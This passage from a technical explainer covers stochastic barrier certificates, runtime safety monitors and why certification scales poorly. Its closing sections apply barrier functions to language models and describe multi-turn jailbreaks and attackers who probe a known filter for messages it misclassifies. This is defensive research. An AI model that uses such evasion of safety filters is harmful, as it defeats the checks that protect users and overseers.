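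Detection takes longer in practice, because the hill steepens gradually and the monitor has to learn when to bet. In the experiments, the median delay from when the robot reached the slope was 441 to 670 observations, depending on how the monitor weighted past observations. At its normal speed, the robot would cross the slope in about 800 steps.

For a persistent violation, Giacobbe and colleagues prove that a monitor with a suitable constant stake detects it with probability at least 1 − γ within

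(8/s²) ln(1/(αργ))

observations. Here s is the average score per step, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, α is the false-alarm level and ρ is the wealth available for the bet. With s = 0.1, ρ = 1 and both error probabilities at 0.05, this is about 4,800 observations. With s = 0.01, it is about 480,000.

Violations that occur only in some places are harder to detect, because observations from elsewhere reduce the monitor's accumulated evidence of a violation. The table shows how many of the 50 runs had an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in observations. Each run lasted up to 32,768 observations, and the false-alarm level was 0.05.

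| Change to the system | Share of steps violating the condition | All past steps weighted equally | Recent steps weighted more | Steps from nearby states weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Random bursts of water into a tank | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
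| Linear controller 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the heated building, the certificate allows B to rise slightly on average. The expected change stays below this allowance on most steps, so a monitor that treats all states alike never bets enough. A monitor that gives nearby states more weight can bet mainly where B has previously risen by more than the allowance. With the slightly weakened linear controller, every step violates the condition, but by too little to distinguish from the noise.

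Cao and colleagues measured false alarms by running 1,000 trajectories of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. They compared two monitors at the 5 per cent level. The simple monitor raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. The adaptive one bases its stake on recent changes in B and does not bet while B is falling.

| Certificate | Highest alarm rate at any start (simple / adaptive) | Share of starts with an alarm rate above 5% (simple / adaptive) |
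|---|---|---|
| Valid, one-dimensional system | 4.8% / 0.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Valid, Van der Pol oscillator | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Same oscillator, with an extra push from step 100 | 100% / 92.0% | 18.1% / 82.1% |
| Invalid neural certificate | 69.4% / 96.3% | 24.0% / 79.0% |

The simple monitor works well only where B starts close to zero. If B starts above 0.05, it would have to exceed 1 to trigger an alarm.

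### What an alarm can prevent

An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition is false, not a prediction that the system will fail. In the oscillator with the extra push, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm under a stricter early threshold, and none left the safe set. Even a valid certificate with B = 0.1 at the start allows up to one run in ten to fail, and most of those failures may occur without an alarm. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove the certificate valid, because the system may not have visited the states where the condition is false.

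Cao and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm to test whether alarms can prevent failures. A pre-trained model turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers added faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. Each alarm made the arm stop and lock its brakes.

Among the 180 faulty runs, the stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. The number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. At least 54 of the 137 runs with an alarm would have stayed inside the box anyway. In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence.

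These results depend on a threshold that is lower early in the run, which gives faster alarms but weakens the guarantee. The false-alarm probability could be as high as 27 per cent, compared with at most 10 per cent for the standard threshold, although none of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm. There were 40 unsafe runs with the standard threshold and 65 with a threshold that is higher early in the run.

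The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so over 1,000 flights at the 5 per cent level, an operator could see 50 false alarms. Limiting the probability of even one false alarm across all the flights to 5 per cent means raising the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Since wealth grows exponentially during a persistent violation, detection then takes about three times as long.

A robot arm with brakes can safely stop when an alarm is raised, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. For the drone, an alarm helps only if it comes while a backup controller can still keep the drone safe.

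## What limits the size of system that can be certified

The time and memory needed to compute a certificate depend mainly on the system's dimension, which is its number of state variables. A method that takes seconds in two dimensions may need more memory in six than any computer has. Long time horizons and very rare failures also limit what can be certified, even in one dimension.

### Grids

A grid with m cells along each of d axes has m^d cells. With 100 cells per axis, that is 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10⁸ in four. For each action, an interval model also needs a table with a lower and an upper probability for every pair of cells. At 16 bytes per pair, one full table takes 1.6 gigabytes in two dimensions, 16 terabytes in three and 160 petabytes in four.

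Most of these probabilities are close to zero, so the computer doesn't have to store them all. Suppose each coordinate moves like the random walk, with cells of width 0.02. An analyst can count every step longer than four standard deviations as a failure, which adds about 0.00006 per axis to the risk of each step. That leaves about 41 possible destinations along each axis, but in four dimensions each cell still has 2.8 million destinations, and the table takes up about 4.5 petabytes.

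In practice, high-dimensional grids are therefore very coarse. Mazouz and colleagues covered the state space of their eight-dimensional quadrotor with 65,536 cells, the equivalent of four per axis, and proved that the quadrotor would stay safe for ten steps with probability at least 0.50. Using 128,000 cells doubled the computing time and raised the bound to 0.56. Halving the cell width along all eight axes would multiply the number of cells by 256.

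### Polynomials

In sum-of-squares programming, the size of the matrix depends on the dimension d and the degree of the polynomial. For degree 8, the matrix has one row for each monomial of degree up to 4, so its side is the binomial coefficient C(d + 4, 4). The solver also has to match all C(d + 8, 8) coefficients of the polynomial. Standard interior-point solvers usually build a second matrix with one row and one column per polynomial coefficient, and this second matrix often exhausts the memory first.

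| Dimension | Side of the sum-of-squares matrix | Coefficients to match | Memory for the second matrix, if dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 16 kilobytes |
| 6 | 210 | 3,003 | 72 megabytes |
| 12 | 1,820 | 125,970 | 127 gigabytes |
| 20 | 10,626 | 3,108,105 | 77 terabytes |

For a fixed degree, the number of monomials grows only polynomially with the dimension d. C(d + 4, 4), for example, grows like the fourth power of d. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the growth as exponential, which is true if the degree has to rise with the dimension. If the degree is twice the dimension, each extra dimension makes the side of the matrix almost four times as long. The side is 924 in six dimensions and 2.7 million in twelve.

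Nonlinear dynamics also raise the degree of the polynomial in the growth condition. If the next state is a cubic polynomial in the current state and B has degree 8, the expected next value of B generally has degree 24. In six dimensions, the matrix for the growth condition then has 18,564 rows instead of 210.

Mazouz and colleagues reached these limits on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. For a six-dimensional quadrotor without obstacles, a certificate of degree 8 proved a safety probability of 0.900 in 2.4 hours, and degree 12 ran out of memory. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor, degree 2 took about four hours and proved nothing, and degree 4 ran out of memory, even though a degree-4 polynomial in eight variables needs only a 45-by-45 matrix. The formulas above give only a minimum, because the multipliers need matrices of their own. The quadrotor's controller also switches between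 modes, which probably adds further conditions.

### Neural certificates

Training a neural certificate scales well, because the program can sample as many or as few states as time allows. Checking the trained certificate is the difficult part. If the verifier needs a grid spacing of 0.002 on a state space with sides of length 2, it must check a million points in two dimensions, 10¹² in four and 10¹⁸ in six. At a million points per second, these checks would take one second, twelve days and about 32,000 years.

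A verifier can save much of this work by splitting only the cells where the check fails, but random noise adds to it. If the noise has four components and the verifier divides the range of each into ten parts, it has to bound the network's next value 10,000 times for every cell of the state space. Mazouz and colleagues ran neural certificates only on their two-dimensional systems, partly because of memory limits. The largest system Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti certified in their 2022 paper was the three-dimensional car.

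Verifiers can also use a logic solver to search for a counterexample instead of checking cells, but the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, ran Fossil 2.0, a tool that improves its certificates by searching for counterexamples, on a population model without noise. Fossil certified the two-dimensional version in 47.5 seconds but did not finish the three-dimensional version within 12 hours.

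### Long horizons and rare failures

A drone controller that acts 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour. To keep the failure probability of a one-hour flight below 0.001, both the average risk per step and the allowance β of an additive certificate have to stay below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Semidefinite solvers commonly stop when their errors are around 10⁻⁸, which is more than the allowance. A grid method needs 360,000 rounds of the recursion for the same flight, and each round can add to the error. Longer time steps would reduce the number of rounds, but the guarantee would miss more of what happens between steps.

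Rare failures need finer grids because a small error in position changes the probability by a larger factor in the tail of a distribution. In the random walk, cells of width 0.02 have roughly the same effect as moving the wall 0.1 closer over ten steps. With the usual noise, whose standard deviation is 0.1, this roughly doubles the probability of ending beyond the wall. If the standard deviation is 0.05 instead, that probability is only about one in a million for a walk starting at 0.25, and the same shift makes it nearly twenty times as large. The grid's bound is then still small, but many times the true value.

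An ordinary safety target can also become a rare-failure problem as a system grows. If a system consists of 100 independent random walks and fails when any one of them leaves its interval, the failure probability rises from 0.0116 for a single walk to 0.69 for the system. To bring the system's probability down to 0.01, each walk would have to fail with a probability of only about 0.0001. Even an exact computation would not avoid this, because the risk itself grows with the number of parts.

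### The largest certified systems

The table lists the largest system for each kind of method covered here, together with some smaller ones for comparison.

| Method and source | System | Random or deterministic | Horizon | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone neural certificate (Alavi and colleagues, 2026) | Oscillator network, 13,659 dimensions | Deterministic | Unlimited | The controller always keeps it safe | 13 minutes |
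| Monotone neural certificate (Alavi and colleagues, 2026) | Traffic network, 1,000 dimensions | Deterministic, with any inflow up to a limit | Unlimited | Always safe | 9 minutes |
| One polynomial per step (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) | Quadrotor with a moving obstacle, 4 dimensions | Random | 10 steps | Safe with probability at least 0.95 | 12 minutes |
| Piecewise-constant certificate (Mazouz and colleagues, 2024) | Linearised quadrotor, 8 dimensions | Random | 10 steps | At least 0.56 | 11.6 hours |
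| Sum-of-squares certificate (Mazouz and colleagues, 2024) | Linearised quadrotor, 6 dimensions | Random | 10 steps | At least 0.90 | 2.4 hours |
| Neural certificate (Mazouz and colleagues, 2024) | Pendulum modelled by a neural network, 2 dimensions | Random | 10 steps | At least 0.999 | 1.2 hours |
| Convex sets (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) | Linear chain, 40 dimensions | Random | 5 steps | At least 0.90 for a limited set of starts | 12 minutes |
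| StocHy's interval grid (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) | Linear system, 2 dimensions | Random | 10 steps | At least 0.60 for some starts | Not given as a figure |

Both systems in the table with a thousand or more dimensions are deterministic, and the largest random one is linear. Among random systems with more complicated dynamics or controllers, the largest has eight dimensions, and its bound is weak.

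The StocHy result is now out of date. In the same comparison, the tool's finer grids became impractical from four dimensions onwards. A step of 0.15 on an interval of length 2 means at least 13 cells per axis, or nearly 30,000 cells in four dimensions. A full table of transition probabilities between these cells would take about 13 gigabytes of memory, and the laptop had 7.5.

The times in the table can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different computers and problems. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which describes an annual friendly competition between verification tools for stochastic models, introduced simplified benchmarks because some of the tools had not been directly comparable before. It also added three recent tools and a new benchmark based on a water distribution network.

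### Linear systems and sparse ones

A linear system can be analysed without a grid if the noise is Gaussian and the commands are fixed in advance, because its whole path then has a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance can be computed by matrix multiplication. Vinod and Oishi used this method on a chain of 40 variables in which each variable drives the ones before it. All the variables had to stay within 10 of zero for four steps and within 8 at the fifth.

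Describing the result as 40-dimensional overstates it somewhat. The algorithm searched in only eight directions, so the certified set has at most eight corners. Eight points span at most seven dimensions, and a set with volume in 40 dimensions needs at least 41 corners. A random error in all 40 starting values would therefore almost certainly put the system outside the certified set. The computation took roughly 100 seconds per direction, so searching 41 directions would still be practical. In the comparison with StocHy, however, Vinod and Oishi used 2^d directions for a d-dimensional system, which would be about a trillion in 40 dimensions.

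Sparsity means that each variable depends directly on only a few others. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, Mathiesen's doctoral thesis (2026), introduces factored interval models, which use this structure to save memory. For example, if the noise acts independently on each coordinate, the probability of landing in a cell is a product of one probability per axis. With four dimensions and 100 cells per axis, the computer can then store 400 intervals for each starting cell instead of 10⁸. If the next value of each coordinate also depends on only two of the present coordinates, four million intervals describe the whole system and take up 64 megabytes instead of 160 petabytes.

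Mathiesen also found that factoring tightens the bounds, because it rules out some combinations of probabilities that an adversary could otherwise choose. But at 100 cells per axis, the four-dimensional model still has 10⁸ cells, and the recursion must compute a value for each one at every step. An eight-dimensional model would have 10¹⁶. The thesis speeds up the recursion by spreading the sorting and adding over many processors, but even a thousandfold speed-up is enough for only one more dimension, because each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by 100.

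Sparsity can shrink polynomial certificates as well. For a chain of 20 variables, the analyst can restrict B to a sum of terms that each involve three neighbouring variables. At degree 8, the solver can then use 18 matrices of size 35 × 35 instead of one of size 10,626 × 10,626. The growth condition needs somewhat larger matrices, because the dynamics mix neighbouring groups. However, the search misses every certificate that doesn't have this form.

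### Splitting a system into parts

Compositional techniques find a certificate for each part of a system and then combine these certificates. In their survey, Lavaei and colleagues present these techniques as a possible way to avoid the growth in computation as a system's dimension increases.

Consider a row of 100 rooms. Let x_i be the deviation of room i from its target temperature, scaled so that the system fails if any deviation reaches 1 in either direction. Each room keeps 0.6 of its own deviation, takes on 0.3 of its left neighbour's, and receives independent noise with standard deviation 0.01. Use x_i² as the function for room i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

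(0.6x_i + 0.3x_{i−1})² ≤ 0.54x_i² + 0.27x_{i−1}².

Each x_i² therefore contributes at most 0.54x_i² to its own room's next value and 0.27x_i² to its right neighbour's, or 0.81x_i² in total. Since 0.81 is below 1, the sum B of all the squares is a certificate for the whole building. The noise adds at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 per step. If every room starts at its target, the failure probability over ten steps is at most 0.1, and proving this took one inequality with two variables.

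The method fails if the rooms influence each other too strongly. With 0.8 in place of 0.6, the total contribution would be 1.21, and the sum of squares could grow at every step.

A simple combination can also give a very loose bound. The standard deviation of each room's temperature never exceeds 0.023, so the limit is more than 40 standard deviations away and the true failure probability is practically zero. Yet the bound grows in proportion to the number of rooms and would reach 1 with 1,000 rooms. Functions steeper than the square would give a much tighter bound.

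Even when the parts don't interact, their bounds accumulate. The hyperbolic cosine certificate bounds the failure probability of one random walk by 0.0614. Adding the bounds for 17 independent walks gives more than 1, while their true failure probability is 0.18. Multiplying the lower bounds on their safety probabilities gives a tighter failure bound of 0.66. Decomposition makes large certificates easy to compute, but each part therefore needs a tight bound.

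Lavaei and colleagues list the compositional construction of interval models and the compositional synthesis of controllers among the open problems of the field.

### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Road traffic can behave like this, because more cars entering a road now never means fewer cars on it later. Alavi and colleagues combine monotone dynamics with an upper-closed unsafe set, which means that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. The set of states with too many cars on some stretch of road is upper-closed.

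A deterministic monotone system is safe for all permitted inputs if and only if a monotone barrier certificate exists. Within a rectangular cell, such a certificate is highest at the upper corner. The next state is also highest when the system starts from that corner with the highest input, so the verifier can check the corners instead of the whole cell. It can do this by querying a simulator, without knowing the equations. The certificate is a neural network built so that its output never falls when an input rises.

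In this setting, the safety problem becomes much easier. Suppose every starting state lies below a state z in every coordinate, and let ū be the highest input. If z is safe and one step from z with input ū leads to a state no higher than z in any coordinate, then every run stays below z forever. One simulated step is enough to prove this, whatever the dimension. When the inputs are control actions instead of disturbances, the lowest action is always the safest.

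The sample counts also suggest that the method relies heavily on a few simulated runs. Alavi and colleagues use a condition that looks K steps ahead. In all their reported runs on large systems, the number of samples is n + 3K + 1, where n is the dimension. For the traffic network, K is 50,000, so 150,000 of the 151,001 samples come from the term 3K. When they set K to 1 on a two-dimensional traffic example, the method needed 103,000 cells. Computing time grows faster than the number of samples. For a model of ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA, doubling both K and the dimension, from 500 to 1,000, raised the time from about one hour to nearly four.

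Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding tracks a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate, which can be very conservative. For example, a system that rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step never changes the state's distance from the centre. But if the limits form a square, the smallest upright square that contains it after one rotation is 1.41 times as wide. After ten steps, the limits are 32 times as far apart as at the start.

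The theorems don't cover random disturbances. They allow the input to take any value in a fixed box, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. The order argument still carries over to probabilities if the next state rises with the present state for every value of the noise. If two runs start at x and y, with x below y, and receive the same noise, the run from x always stays below the run from y. Whenever the run from x fails, the run from y therefore fails too, so the failure probability is highest at the top of X_0.

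An engineer who knows that a system has this property can simulate it from a single start. Three thousand runs without a failure from the highest state in X_0 would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.001 from every start, in any number of dimensions. The random walk is monotone, but its unsafe set is not upper-closed because there is a wall on each side. Treating the walls separately gives a failure bound of about 0.023 for the whole initial set, twice the true value. Lavaei and colleagues name monotonicity in stochastic hybrid systems as a direction for future research.

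### What general-purpose AI systems lack

A certificate requires a state, a model of how the state changes, and a set of unsafe states. An engineer can write down all three for a drone, but for a general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that browses the web and runs programs, each is missing or far too large.

The state of a language model agent would have to include everything that affects what happens next. The model's context alone, if it holds 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^500,000 possible values. The state would also include files, web pages and the people the agent deals with. The model's internal activations are continuous, but they have thousands of dimensions for every token.

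The transition model for a language model is partly known. The weights determine the probability of each next token, so the text is a random process with a computable transition kernel as long as no outside input intervenes. But nobody has a trusted model of how a user will reply or what a program will do to a company's network. The unsafe set is just as hard to define, because the same instructions for handling a chemical may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A list of forbidden texts therefore can't capture the harm.

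*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a research programme to supply these missing parts. It calls for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A barrier certificate for a drone is a small example. The dynamics and the noise distribution are the world model, the unsafe set is the specification, and the program that checks the conditions on B is the verifier.

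Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof applies to a model and not to the physical world. Dickson doubts that anyone can model threats such as a new pathogen accurately enough for the proof to mean much. The drone's certificate has the same weakness in a milder form. A world model can allow for a wider range of possibilities as a precaution, but the bound then has to cover the worst of them and may become too loose to be useful.

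The objection is weaker for narrow applications. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. The programme originally planned for advanced AI to help experts write models and specifications for particular tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, and then to produce controllers with proofs that a separate program can check. A certificate is conceivable for an electricity grid because it has measurable states and known physics. The number of state variables would still be a problem unless the grid had some of the structure described above.

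### Barrier functions for language models

Some researchers apply barrier functions directly to text. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue use a second language model to score the text written so far. The score h is positive if the text is acceptable. Before the main model adds a token, a filter removes the candidates that would lower h too quickly, using the same kind of condition as a discrete-time safety filter:

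h(text with the new token) ≥ ρh(text so far), with ρ between 0 and 1.

The filter can check each candidate exactly, so it does not have to average over noise. If the text starts with a positive score and some candidate always passes, the score never becomes negative. This proof holds for texts of any length, but it covers only the score the model assigns. If the scoring model wrongly accepts a harmful answer, the filter lets it through without contradicting the theorem. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and their results apply only to the kinds of text tested.

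Multi-turn jailbreaking attacks lead a model towards a forbidden answer over several messages, each of which may look harmless. To defend against these attacks, Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu treat a whole conversation as a dynamical system in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025). They learn a compact state for the conversation and a neural barrier function on that state, and block messages that the function predicts will lead to harm. In their experiments, this stopped more attacks than the defences they compared it with.

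In a conversation filter, both the state and the barrier function come from data, and checking the barrier condition for every conversation would require a bound on what a user might write next. Without such a bound, the results measure only how well the filter resists the attacks tested. An attacker who knows the filter can search for messages it misclassifies, so the failure rate on a fixed set of tests does not bound the failure rate against that attacker.
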